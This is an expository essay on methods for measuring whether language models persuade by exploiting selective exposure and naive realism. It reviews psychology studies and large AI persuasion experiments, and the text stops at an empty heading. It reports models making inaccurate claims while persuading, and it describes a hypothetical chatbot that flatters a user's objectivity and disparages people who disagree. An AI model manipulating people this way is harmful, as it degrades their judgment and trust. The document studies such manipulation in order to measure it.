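# Measuring How Language Models Exploit Selective Exposure and Naive Realism When They Persuade

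## Persuasion, selective exposure and naive realism

A large language model is a computer program trained on a vast amount of text to write replies, and a chatbot is such a model set up for conversation. Researchers usually test whether these systems can change minds by assigning people to a message or conversation about a claim, then comparing their agreement afterwards with that of a control group. The average difference is the persuasion effect. These tests leave out two habits people have outside the laboratory. People tend to choose sources that fit what they already believe (selective exposure), and to treat their own view as plain fact and other people's dissent as bias (naive realism). A model could in principle gain influence from either habit without offering a better argument. Measuring whether one does requires careful definitions, because psychologists use several terms with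 overlapping meanings and philosophers disagree about where persuasion becomes manipulation.

### Persuasion and manipulation

El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, define persuasion as influence that shapes a person's beliefs or actions and that the person could, at least in theory, resist. This definition excludes threats of violence. It includes both rational persuasion, which relies on relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence, and manipulation, which exploits cognitive biases and mental shortcuts or misrepresents information, in ways likely to degrade the person's decision-making. Some writers use "persuasion" only for the rational kind, but the broader definition suits measurement better because a persuasion effect is a change in belief, whatever produced it.

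El-Sayed and colleagues define a model's output as manipulative if it is likely to convince people by the means they list, regardless of intent. An evaluator can therefore apply their definition without first deciding whether a language model intends anything. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, whose account of manipulation is among the most influential, instead require the influence to be intentional and covert.

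The line between the two kinds of persuasion is hard to draw. El-Sayed and colleagues concede that it rarely holds up in practice, as when a fitness coach cites sound medical evidence and shames the client about his body in the same session. Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in politics*, calls distinguishing manipulation from persuasion and coercion both important and difficult. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains much of the difficulty by surveying rival accounts, each of which has awkward cases. If manipulation is hidden influence, then nagging and guilt trips don't count, since the target can hardly fail to notice them. If it is any non-rational influence, then graphic warnings about smoking count, and so does dressing up for a job interview. Other accounts treat manipulation as tricking a person into a faulty belief, an unwarranted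 emotion or a misplaced focus of attention, which covers Iago but not plain peer pressure. Accounts based on pressure cover peer pressure but not Iago. Shlomo Cohen argues that no sharp boundary exists.

The dispute over what counts as manipulation matters for these two biases because a model can exploit them with true statements. For example, a chatbot might give a user only accurate facts that all support the user's own side. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes a similar worry about "nudges" (small changes in how a choice is presented), since even a purely informational nudge might manipulate through the selection of what it presents. On the trickery account, the chatbot manipulates if it draws too much attention to the less relevant facts. On the hidden-influence account, it depends on whether the user could easily spot the selection. Philosophers probably won't settle the dispute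 soon, so it seems more useful to follow Anne Barnhill's advice, which is to find the specific feature of the influence that prompts the charge of manipulation and ask whether that feature is a problem. Here the feature is the extra influence that a message gains from a bias in its audience when the facts stay the same, and researchers can measure that under any of these definitions.

### Selective exposure

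Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance (1957) made selective exposure a central topic in social psychology. Festinger held that people find inconsistency among their beliefs uncomfortable, and that this discomfort motivates them much as hunger does. After committing to an opinion or decision, people can limit the discomfort by seeking information that supports it and avoiding information that does not.

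In the standard test of the theory, participants state an attitude, make a decision or report something they have done, such as smoking. The researcher then offers them a list of article titles or summaries, typically half for their position and half against, and counts how many they pick from each side. In an early version, Adams (1961) asked mothers whether heredity or environment mattered more in a child's development, then let them choose a speech on either side. They overwhelmingly chose the speech that agreed with their view.

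Freedman and Sears reviewed 14 research reports in 1965 and found that experiments with a free choice contradicted the theory about as often as they confirmed it. They accepted that people mostly meet agreeable information in daily life, but attributed this to surroundings such as a person's job, schooling and friends, rather than to choice. They called this *de facto* selective exposure. Similarly, if a log shows that conservatives mostly use a conservative chatbot, researchers can't conclude that they prefer it for its politics. A test has to offer both kinds of source before it can detect a preference.

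In *Feeling Validated Versus Being Correct*, Hart, Albarracín and colleagues (2009) pooled 91 studies with just under 8,000 participants. They measured how much more people preferred agreeable information to disagreeable information, and expressed the difference as *d*, in units of the standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores spread). The average was *d* = 0.36, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.34 to 0.39. They converted odds to *d* by dividing the natural logarithm of the odds by 1.81, so 0.36 corresponds to odds of about 1.92 to 1, or roughly 66 agreeable choices in every 100 when a person must take one item or the other. Albarracín told the University of Illinois News Bureau that people are willing to seek out the other side close to one time in three.

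The bias varied widely around this average, and that variation matters more than the average to someone designing a test. The bias was stronger for politics (0.46), and about twice as strong on issues tied to people's lasting values as on other issues (0.51 against 0.24). It disappeared when the items clearly came from amateurs. It reversed, to −0.39, when opposing information was more useful for a task, such as preparing to debate someone from the other side, though that figure rests on only 11 of the 300 groups in the analysis. People deeply committed to a view showed more bias, while people confident in their view showed less, perhaps because they expected to be able to answer a challenge. Commitment and confidence often go together, so a questionnaire with only the question "how strongly do you hold this view?" won't distinguish them.

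It is uncertain how far these findings apply to chatbots. University students made up 84% of the groups, the median year of publication was 1981, and the search for studies ended in February 2008. The few groups that were not made up entirely of students showed a larger bias (0.66 against 0.35). The typical participant chose among four articles, two on each side, and articles, unlike chatbots, cannot respond to the reader. The 0.36 figure probably does not carry over unchanged to a choice between conversational partners, but it is a reasonable starting point for planning a sample.

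Preferring agreeable sources also does not cut people off from opposing views. Bright, Marchal and colleagues (2020), in *Echo Chambers Exist! (But They're Full of Opposing Views)*, cite repeated surveys in which internet users, especially the politically engaged, often report encountering opposing opinions. Their own data come from Stormfront, a white nationalist forum that has a section for opposing views. From some 280,000 contributions made between 2011 and 2013, they conclude that hostile opinions helped to keep members engaged, because members joined in to undermine them. One extremist forum cannot represent ordinary users, but the finding counts against any test that treats contact with opposing views as proof that selective exposure has failed, since such contact does not show how people respond to those views. Festinger had already described one possible response, in which listeners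 reduce dissonance by deciding that the speaker is ignorant or bigoted.

### Naive realism and the bias blind spot

In philosophy, naive realism is the doctrine that we perceive objects directly, with no process in between. Lee Ross and his colleagues introduced the psychological term in the 1990s for an assumption people make about themselves. People may make this assumption whether or not the philosophical doctrine is true.

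Ross and Andrew Ward (1996) set out the assumption in three tenets:

1. I see the world objectively and without bias.
2. Other people will reach my conclusions if they have the same information and reason about it properly.
3. People who still disagree with me must be uninformed, irrational or biased.

The order affects persuasion. Someone who thinks her opponents lack information will try to inform them. The Association for Psychological Science's *Peace in the Middle East May Be Impossible*, which quotes Ross on the subject, describes how, when this fails in political conflicts, people think the other side has heard the truth and rejected it, and so conclude that it must be biased.

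A classic 1954 study shows how sincerely people can assume that they see events objectively. Students from Dartmouth and Princeton watched the same film of a rough football match between their universities, and the Princeton students counted twice as many infractions by the Dartmouth team as the Dartmouth students did. Opposing partisans have likewise each judged the same news report to favour the other side.

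Emily Pronin, Daniel Lin and Lee Ross (2002) coined the term *bias blind spot* for the related tendency to recognise bias in others but miss it in oneself. Stanford students rated themselves as less prone to a range of biases than the average student. In a follow-up, most students rated themselves above average on personal qualities such as considerateness. The researchers then told them that 70 to 80 per cent of people overrate themselves on such qualities. Even so, 63 per cent maintained that their ratings were objective, and another 13 per cent thought they had been too modest. In a later sample of more than 600 Americans, over 85 per cent believed they were less biased than the average American, and one person believed they were more biased.

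Pronin and Matthew Kugler trace the blind spot to the evidence people use. People judge others by their behavior, but judge themselves by looking inward for a biased motive. They find none, because bias mostly works outside awareness. The blind spot is unrelated to decision-making skill, so an evaluator cannot assume that more skilled participants are free of it. It varies from person to person in a stable way, and Scopelliti and colleagues (2015) published a scale that researchers can use to sort participants by the strength of their blind spot.

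Naive realism gives people a ready reason to trust or dismiss a source. In a street survey from the 1980s, 90 per cent of American pedestrians supported a nuclear disarmament proposal when told it came from Ronald Reagan, and 44 per cent when told it came from Mikhail Gorbachev. Some of that gap may be reasonable, because a proposer's identity can be evidence about what the proposal contains or conceals. A test of naive realism therefore has to separate reasonable caution about a source from people's belief that someone who disagrees with them must be biased.

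### Confirmation bias and biased assimilation

"Confirmation bias" has no single meaning in this field. Frimer (2017) treats it as the joint product of at least three processes: people seek out information that supports their beliefs, interpret information as supporting them, and remember the supportive parts. Hart and colleagues note that others use the term only for seeking out supportive information, for which they prefer "congeniality bias". *Understanding dynamics of polarization via multiagent social simulation* uses it to mean taking agreeable evidence at face value while criticizing disagreeable evidence. A claim that a chatbot "exploits confirmation bias" could therefore refer to any of these, and they require different experiments.

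Uneven scrutiny of evidence is better called biased assimilation, and the standard demonstration is by Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper (1979). They recruited students who supported or opposed the death penalty and had them all read about two studies, one suggesting that it deters murder and one suggesting that it does not. Each group found the study that supported its own view more convincing and criticized the other. Facts can still influence settled opinions, since later experiments have found that people on every side moved towards the evidence.

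Nobody in that experiment chose what to read, so selective exposure played no part in it. A person may also weigh every article she reads fairly and still read only one side. Hart and colleagues excluded studies of selective interpretation, so their figure of 0.36 describes only what people choose to see. Their example of an excluded study is a 1995 experiment on naive realism by Robinson, Keltner, Ward and Ross. Biased assimilation concerns how people judge what they see, and naive realism concerns whom they trust. These two overlap when someone rejects a study because its author "obviously has an agenda", and a researcher can only separate them by varying the evidence and the source independently.

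### One user, three points of influence

Nadia, a shop owner, opposes a plan to charge drivers for entering her city's centre. She can ask one of two chatbots about it. A neighbour who shares her view recommends one, and a newspaper that supports the charge runs the other. She picks the one her neighbour recommended. If she chose it because she expected it to agree with her, that is selective exposure. If she used it only because it came installed on her phone, that is *de facto* selective exposure, which reveals little about her preferences. If she were due to debate a supporter of the charge the next evening, she might well open the newspaper's chatbot instead.

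Nadia asks whether such charges work. The chatbot describes two studies of equal quality, one in which shops lost trade and one in which traffic fell and trade held up. She objects that the second covers only one year, but doesn't raise the same objection to the first, which also covers one year. This is biased assimilation, and the chatbot has done nothing to encourage it. If the chatbot had mentioned only the first study, her opinion might have hardened by the same amount, but the cause would have been the chatbot's selection, and even a fair-minded reader could have moved the same way. Her questionnaire answers would then look the same in both cases, so a researcher also needs a record of what the chatbot told her.

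Afterwards Nadia rates the chatbot as very fair because, she says, it just gave her the facts. Her brother, who supports the charge, reads the same conversation and finds it slanted. Neither rating alone shows whether the chatbot was fair, but naive realism would predict the gap between them. A chatbot could also exploit naive realism directly by saying that people who support the charge have fallen for the council's publicity. This would give Nadia a reason to discount her brother's view the next time he raises the subject, and perhaps to go back to the chatbot rather than to him, without telling her anything about traffic or trade. If a researcher had assigned her to the chatbot and asked only how far she supported the charge before and after, the data would include her change of opinion but not her choice of source or her reasons for trusting it.

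## What tests on fixed claims measure

The standard test of persuasion is a fixed-claim test, in which the researchers pick the claim. It uses forced exposure, meaning that participants meet the persuader whether or not they would have chosen it. Such a test would have missed Nadia's choice of chatbot and her reasons for trusting it. Most of what researchers know about how well language models persuade comes from these tests, and anyone who wants to measure how models exploit a bias will probably start by modifying one.

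### The standard procedure

A fixed-claim test has five steps:

1. The researchers choose a claim and decide which side the persuader will argue.
2. They ask each participant how far he or she agrees with the claim.
3. They assign participants at random to a persuader (a written message or a conversation) or to a control group.
4. They ask everyone the same question again.
5. They subtract the control group's average change from the persuaded group's average change.

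Suppose researchers want to know whether a chatbot can win support for the charge on drivers in Nadia's city. They recruit 400 residents, who rate their agreement with the charge from 0 to 100. Half then talk to a chatbot that argues for the charge, and the other half talk to one that discusses gardening.

| Group | Average before | Average after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot arguing for the charge | 40 | 51 | +11 |
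| Chatbot discussing gardening | 41 | 43 | +2 |

The persuasion effect is 11 − 2 = 9 points. The gardening group heard no argument, so its 2-point shift must have another cause, such as a second chance to think about the question or a news story that morning. Assignment to the groups was random, so the researchers can expect the same 2-point shift in the other group's answers.

Most of the large studies use a slightly different calculation. The persuaded group happened to start one point lower, but people who start a point lower usually finish less than a full point lower. Analysts therefore estimate *b*, how strongly the first answer predicts the second, and correct for only that much of the gap: (51 − 43) − *b* × (40 − 41). If *b* is 0.8, the effect is 8.8. Simply subtracting one group's change from the other's is the same as setting *b* to 1. In large random samples the two methods give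 nearly the same answer, but this correction usually makes the estimate more precise.

What researchers can conclude from a test depends on its precision. If people's changes have a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error in this example is 20 × √(1/200 + 1/200) = 2, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 5 to 13. The researchers can be confident that the chatbot persuades people, but they could not distinguish it from a rival with an effect of 7 points.

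A control group that does nothing between the two questions shows how far opinions drift without persuasion. A control group that chats with an AI about gardening also accounts for the novelty and effort of the conversation. Neither controls for the wish to please the researchers, since only people who heard an argument can guess which way they are supposed to move.

### Written arguments

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, ran an early test of this kind and described it in *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models* (2024). In this static test, each participant read a single written message. The researchers drew up 56 claims on 28 topics, such as the ethics of space exploration. Human volunteers and several Claude models each wrote arguments of about 250 words for the claims. Three people read each argument and rated their support for its claim from 1 to 7 before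 and after reading. The test had 3,832 participants. Arguments by Claude 3 Opus, then the company's most capable model, did not differ significantly from the human ones in persuasiveness. Most readers' ratings stayed the same or rose by one point.

The control was weak because it used indisputable facts, such as the freezing point of water. Participants hardly changed their answers after reading arguments against these facts, and Anthropic concluded that the control had worked as intended. But someone who wants to seem open-minded can easily add a point to a rating about space exploration, and would look foolish doing the same for the freezing point of water. Asking people twice about the original 56 claims, with no argument in between, would have been a better check.

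The researchers also chose topics on which few people hold firm views, because they expected opinions on them to change more easily. This choice makes sense for comparing models, but it moves the test away from the value-laden issues where Hart and colleagues found selective exposure to be strongest.

A much larger static test followed within weeks. *Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion* (2024) describes an experiment on ten policy issues with 25,982 American adults, and concludes that increasing model size would soon stop making messages noticeably more persuasive. This conclusion applied only to single messages, and later experiments with conversations produced larger effects.

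### Conversations

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science*, reports the largest of these experiments. British adults discussed politics with one of 19 language models, which was instructed to argue for a set position on one of 707 issues. The published sample size of 76,977 counts people once for each of the three studies they joined, and 42,357 different individuals took part. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. They could leave after two exchanges and still be paid, yet the average conversation lasted seven exchanges and nine minutes.

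Some participants read a 200-word message by the same model instead. GPT-4o's message moved people by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the model moved people 2.9 points more. For GPT-4.5, the message moved people by 6.9 points and a conversation by 3.6 more. Some of this gain may come from length, since a chatbot can write far more than 200 words in seven exchanges. The comparison therefore shows that conversations persuade more than short messages, but not that they do so because the model responds to the reader.

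A month later, the researchers asked people who had talked to GPT-4o for their opinions again. Among those who answered, 36% of the original effect remained in one set of conversations and 42% in another. If the 9-point effect on opinions of the driver charge faded at the same rate, it would be between 3 and 4 points after a month.

The experiment's size allowed the researchers to compare several ways of making a model more persuasive:

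| Change | Extra persuasion (points) |
|---|---|
| Adding facts about the participant (personalisation) | 0.4 |
| Ten times as much computation in the model's initial training | 1.6 |
| Instructing the model to concentrate on facts and evidence, rather than just to be persuasive | 2.3 |
| For open models, having a second model pick the most persuasive of several draft replies | 2.3 |
| Using the March 2025 version of GPT-4o in place of the August 2024 version | 3.5 |

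Personalisation is the closest of these to exploiting a bias. In the simplest version, the model received the participant's initial rating and written reasons for it. More elaborate versions added details such as age, party, trust in AI and confidence in the opinion. Personalisation added an average of 0.43 points (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64) to the 8.5 points gained without it, and no single method of personalisation added more than one point.

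Models may still gain more than this from selective exposure or naive realism. They received facts about a person, but no instruction to flatter that person's sense of objectivity or to discredit the other side. The average also covers all participants, so it can hide a larger effect in some of them. A tactic that adds 3 points among the most biased tenth and nothing among the rest would add 0.3 points overall. Detecting effects this small requires large samples. With the standard deviation of 20 points from the earlier example, researchers would need about 25,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a half-point effect.

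### Facts and the appearance of fact

Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned each conversation one of eight strategies. Instructing the model to supply facts and evidence worked best, at 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Two strategies that try to tailor the argument to the listener did worse than the plain instruction: moral reframing, which ties the case to the listener's values, and deep canvassing, which starts by drawing out the listener's views.

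The researchers counted the checkable claims in each conversation. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and the number of claims explained 44% of the variation in effects between experimental conditions. Accuracy fell somewhat as the models made more claims. About 81% of claims were accurate overall, but for the newer GPT-4o the share fell from 78% under the other instructions to 62% under the instruction to use facts. In the conditions a statistical model identified as most persuasive, the effect reached 15.9 points and 30% of the claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

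False claims may be a side effect of making many claims rather than the reason the conversations persuade people. When the researchers told one model to fabricate information, it became no more persuasive. This isn't strong evidence, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. But in Anthropic's earlier test, the prompt that let models invent facts was the most persuasive of the four.

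These results are the best reason to doubt that models persuade mainly by exploiting biases. People seem to change their views when they receive many apparent facts, and they change them less when the model does more to suit them. But the number of claims was not assigned at random, as the strategies were, so a fact-heavy conversation may also differ in tone, length and confidence, and may look impartial. Nadia called her chatbot fair because it "just gave her the facts", and a long run of figures could give the same impression to people who assume their own view is plain fact. Counting claims can't show whether people weighed the evidence or took its quantity as a sign of objectivity.

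### Elections and campaign advertisements

Two other projects bring these tests closer to real politics. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, published in *Nature*, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested 12 models across three elections and classified the models' arguments under 27 strategies. They too found that instructions to use information made models more persuasive. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) point out that Lin and colleagues compared models with political advertising only indirectly, using figures for advertisements from earlier experiments on other people.

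Chen and colleagues compared chatbots with an advocate's video in one experiment. In August 2025, they assigned 12,988 Americans to one of two issues, the minimum wage or cheaper college tuition for illegal immigrants. On tuition, participants watched an unrelated video, watched an advocate's video of 30 to 60 seconds, or talked to one of four chatbots. The chatbots raised the share of supporters by 20.3 percentage points and the advocate's video by 13.5. On the minimum wage, a technical fault replaced the advocate's video with a blank page, so the researchers reweighted a figure from one of their earlier studies to match the new sample. The reweighted figure was 5.9 points, compared with 13.6 for the chatbots.

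The chatbots had an advantage in time as well as skill. A typical conversation had seven exchanges and 614 words from the chatbot, while the advertisement lasted a minute at most. The result therefore does not show that a model would persuade more than an advertisement given the same amount of the viewer's attention, though a campaign deciding what to buy may not care why the chatbots did better.

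The 20.3 points also aren't comparable to the 9 or 10 points in the *Science* experiment, because Chen and colleagues counted people as supporters if they agreed at all on a five-point scale. A move from neutral to mild agreement counted as a complete conversion, while a move from strong to mild disagreement counted as no change. The choice of measure affects how the models rank. On the minimum wage, Grok 4 was the least persuasive of the four on the five-point scale, but it beat GPT-4.1 on the share of supporters.

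In November 2025, the researchers ran a second experiment with 6,157 people and newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. This time each chatbot argued against the participant's opinion. Across both experiments, which covered seven models, the Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least.

Chen and colleagues got a different result from the instruction to use facts, which they copied word for word from the *Science* experiment. In their first experiment, it made no difference on average, and it reduced GPT-4.1's effect from 17.1 to 12.7 points. Two issues are too few to overturn a result from 707, and the models were different. But the disagreement shows that the same instruction can affect models differently, so an evaluator who tells a model to flatter its audience's biases should check the transcripts to see whether it did.

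### Expert human persuaders

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (previously titled *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested AI models against people with experience in persuasion or a talent for it. The four experiments cover 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants, who were not told whether their partner was a person or an AI. In the first three experiments, participants discussed one of ten British policy positions, except for a control group that chatted with an AI about something non-political.

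| Human persuaders | Preparation | Effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 randomly chosen laypeople | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | The issues a week in advance | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | About 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | A further 8 hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

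The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues. The coaching tool let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. The last row compares them with the AI in the second experiment alone. Before coaching, they had trailed the AI by 6.0 points in a similar comparison, so the gap seems to have narrowed, though their own improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

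The AI's advantage disappeared when it had to reply at about the length and speed of a person. Without these limits, it replied in under a second with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore delayed its replies to about 92 seconds and aimed for an average length of 51 words. Its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to 0.0, with a confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6. The number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12.

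Models followed the length instruction only loosely, so the researchers reset the target length daily. If *E* is the desired average, *M* the average so far and *p* the share of the sample already collected, the next target is (*E* − *pM*) / (1 − *p*). If the desired average is 51 words and a model has averaged 60 halfway through, its target for the second half is (51 − 30) / 0.5 = 42 words. The final average was 55 words. The method would also suit a test of bias, where a longer, flattering message could seem to work because of its flattery when its length was responsible.

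The constraint changed length and speed together, so it can't show which mattered. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims closely predicted the size of the effect (R² = 0.89, where 1 is a perfect fit), though this rests on only 13 averages. The number of accurate claims alone predicted it less well. Hackenburg and colleagues offer three possible explanations. Each claim may add a little to the effect, a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that suits the listener, or people may take the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case. Only the last is the kind of mental shortcut that El-Sayed and colleagues would call manipulation.

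The fourth experiment measured donations. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity. The AI increased donations by an average of 21.3 pence, and the canvassers by 6.6 pence. This is better evidence than a rating because participants who wanted to please the researchers had to give up some of their own money, although at most £1.

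Most of the change in opinion did not last. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the researchers contacted participants again, and 2,782 people from the first three experiments answered. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation. The researchers did not preregister the follow-up, but even a small effect after so long is hard to explain as politeness towards the experimenter.

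By contrast, *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven earlier studies with 17,422 participants and found no significant difference in persuasiveness between models and people (*g* = 0.02, *p* = .530, where *g* is the difference in standard deviations). This means the models did about as well as people on average, not that they failed to persuade. The searches for studies ended in May 2025. Five of the 12 comparisons involved models from the GPT-3 family, and seven used a single written message, which gave models little chance to benefit from writing quickly.

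The results behind the average also differ a lot. Hölbling and colleagues estimate that 76% of the variation between them reflects real differences rather than chance. The model, the subject and whether there was a conversation together explained most of these differences, but with only 12 results, three factors can seem to explain a lot by chance. The pooled figure is best read as a summary of older models in mixed conditions. The 2026 experiments are a better guide to what recent models can do in a long text conversation.

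### What the average leaves out

These tests randomly assign people to talk to the chatbot or not. If those who talked to it end up 9 points more favourable than those who didn't, the conversation caused the difference, provided that few people dropped out and that those who did were similar in each group. Surveys of people who already use chatbots can't establish cause, because the users may have differed from everyone else to begin with.

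Tests on fixed claims measure the average effect on people who were paid for their attention. Under forced exposure, people who started out opposed change the most, partly because their views have further to move. In the *Science* experiment, the average effect was 9.4 points overall and 15.2 among those who initially disagreed. If selective exposure carries over to chatbots, these people are also the least likely to start such a conversation themselves.

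For example, suppose a chatbot arguing for the driver charge would move 1,000 opponents by an average of 15 points if researchers assigned them all to it, but only 300 would choose to open it. If those 300 are typical, the average change across all 1,000 is 4.5 points. If they are unusually open-minded and move by 20 points, the average is 6. If they open the chatbot to pick a fight, as some opponents of Stormfront did when they joined it, and move by 5 points, the average is 1.5. The forced-exposure result is 15 points in all three cases.

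Participants in these experiments have a little choice over their exposure, because they can leave. But analysts usually treat a person who quits before the second question as missing data. In the 2026 experiments, between 3.5% and 5% of participants quit this early, and in two of the four experiments the rate differed between groups. The researchers checked that these exits could not account for the AI's lead. Someone studying selective exposure, however, would treat an early exit from a disagreeable conversation as a result.

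The tests also provide little evidence of how fair the persuader seemed. Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants to rate, among other things, how strong their partner's arguments were and how much they had learned. The share of false claims barely correlated (0.05) with participants' feeling that the partner had "lied or made things up". Measuring naive realism would require comparing how fair participants find two equally one-sided persuaders, one arguing for their side and one arguing against it.

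Finally, different processes can produce the same average. One chatbot might gain its 9 points for the driver charge by describing good evidence that residents had not seen. Another might describe the same evidence and also tell residents that sensible people like them can see past the shopkeepers' self-interest. If both gain 9 points, the remark may have added nothing, or it may have won over the residents who were surest of their own objectivity and put off the rest. To tell which, the researchers would need to have measured how sure residents were of their objectivity before the conversation, then compared the remark's effect on those who were more and less sure.

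## Separating the effect of a bias from the effect of information

Evidence and flattery can produce the same average shift, so even a large persuasion effect does not show that a model exploited a bias. To isolate the effect of a bias, researchers have to change how well a message suits the bias, keep its information the same, and test whether the change has a larger effect on people with a stronger bias.

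### The exploitation contrast

This comparison needs two messages and two groups of people. Both messages support the same claim with the same facts, but one is fitted to a bias. For naive realism, the fitted message might add that anyone who looks at the charge as objectively as the reader does will see the point. The neutral message has a remark of the same length about something else. Researchers measure the bias beforehand, split people into a strong-bias half and a weak-bias half, and assign the messages at random within each half. The exploitation contrast is then

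(fitted − neutral, strong-bias group) − (fitted − neutral, weak-bias group),

where "fitted" and "neutral" are the average shifts in opinion after each message. Suppose the results look like this:

| Group | Fitted message | Neutral message | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong bias | 9 | 5 | 4 |
| Weak bias | 6 | 5 | 1 |

The contrast is 4 − 1 = 3 points. The remark adds a point even among people with little of the bias, perhaps because it is friendly, and the second subtraction removes that point. Subtraction also removes the 5 points that both groups gain from the neutral message, whether those points come from the facts or from a wish to please the researchers. Researchers therefore don't need a control group to calculate the contrast, but they would need one to claim that either message persuades at all.

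Researchers should still report all four averages. If people in the strong-bias group respond twice as much to any message, the shifts might be 12 points with the remark and 10 without it in that group, and 6 and 5 in the other. The contrast would be 1 point, even though the remark made the message 20% more effective in both groups.

The contrast needs a large sample because it combines four averages, each with its own sampling error. If shifts have a standard deviation of 20 points and each cell has *n* people, the standard error of the contrast is 20 × √(4/*n*), or 40/√*n*. A two-sided 5% test has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 2.8 standard errors. Detecting a 3-point effect with that probability therefore requires *n* = (2.8 × 40 / 3)², which is about 1,400 people per cell, or 5,600 in all.

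The plain difference between the messages takes far fewer people to detect. Across both groups, the fitted message moves people 7.5 points and the neutral one 5, and a total of about 2,000 people would be enough to detect that 2.5-point difference. A team that chose its sample size to detect this difference would have less than a 40% chance of detecting the contrast, and might wrongly conclude that the fitted message works equally well on everyone.

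The figure of 5,600 also depends on how researchers sort people:

- If only the most biased tenth of people respond differently, and the contrast between them and everyone else is 3 points, the test needs about 15,500 people.
- If the scale puts one person in five into the wrong group, the contrast shrinks from 3 points to 1.8 and the required sample nearly triples.
- If researchers use the whole range of scores instead of splitting people in half, they need only about 3,600. This assumes that scores follow a bell curve and that the remark's effect rises steadily with the bias.

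### Measuring a bias is not assigning it

The main flaw in the contrast is that researchers assign the messages at random but only measure the bias. The remark causes both the 4-point and the 1-point effects, but something other than the bias may explain the difference between them. People who score high on naive realism may also be more partisan or less educated. If partisans enjoy hearing that they see clearly because it flatters their party, partisanship explains the 3-point difference.

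A general scale of persuadability doesn't solve the problem. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people answer reasoning questions and then discuss some of them with a language model that argued for an assigned answer, right or wrong. In three experiments, participants also completed the Susceptibility to Persuasion scale, which has ten subscales. Within each experiment, scores were only weakly and inconsistently related to persuasion. When the researchers pooled all three, a score one standard deviation higher was associated with a 3.9 percentage point increase in the model's success rate. Most of this came from one subscale, need for cognition, which measures how willing people are to think hard. People who scored low on it were easier to persuade, while people's own ratings of their expertise did not predict resistance.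 The scale seems mainly to have measured reluctance to work through long arguments, which is neither selective exposure nor naive realism. An evaluator would do better to use a scale made for the specific bias, such as the one for the bias blind spot, and to measure need for cognition as a rival explanation.

When people fill in the scale also matters. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, they did so after their conversations, which could have affected their answers. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) had a similar problem with data from an earlier experiment on conspiracy theories. People who scored higher on open-minded thinking had changed their beliefs more, by 3.7 points per standard deviation, but they had answered the questions about 12 days after the conversation. Some may have called themselves open-minded because they had changed their minds. Average scores were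 about the same in the treated and control groups, which makes this less likely, but measuring the trait first would have ruled it out.

The best remedy is to randomly assign the bias itself. For selective exposure, a researcher could tell a random half of participants that they will have to debate an opponent, since Hart and colleagues' review found that people preferred opposing information when it was useful for a task such as a coming debate. Naive realism looks harder to shift, because most of Pronin's students defended their self-ratings even after learning how common such errors are. Researchers also need to check that any manipulation changed the bias, and the change will probably be smaller than the existing differences between people. If this halves the contrast to 1.5 points, the required sample rises to about 22,000.

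Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) point out in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* that political research on "elaboration" (how much thought a person gives to a message) has often compared people likely to think more with people likely to think less, and has seldom made anyone think harder.

When researchers can't assign the bias, they can adjust for other traits that might explain the result, such as education and partisanship. The statistical model has to let the effect of the remark vary with each of these traits. Adding education only as a separate term lets educated people shift more or less overall, but doesn't let the remark affect them differently. Researchers can adjust this way only for traits they measured.

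Researchers should also name the scale, the cutoff and the exact contrast in a public plan before collecting data. If ten independent subscales have no real effect, the chance that at least one passes a 5% test is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Jones and colleagues corrected for testing multiple subscales, and only need for cognition remained significant.

Finally, the facts have to match. This is easy with written messages, since the same paragraphs can go into both versions, but a live chatbot chooses what to mention as it goes. Argyle and colleagues checked their transcripts by having a model summarise each persuader's core argument in one sentence, then mapping the summaries by similarity of meaning. The summaries overlapped across persuasion strategies, even though the full texts formed separate clusters. This is good evidence that the main arguments were alike, but one-sentence summaries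 wouldn't show if one chatbot cited six studies and another cited two.

Extra facts don't change the contrast if they add equally to both groups' shifts. But a fitted chatbot might make more claims to people with a strong bias, perhaps because they ask more questions. Hackenburg and colleagues found about 0.3 points more persuasion for each additional claim, so ten extra claims to that group alone could produce the whole 3 points.

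### Removing one ingredient at a time

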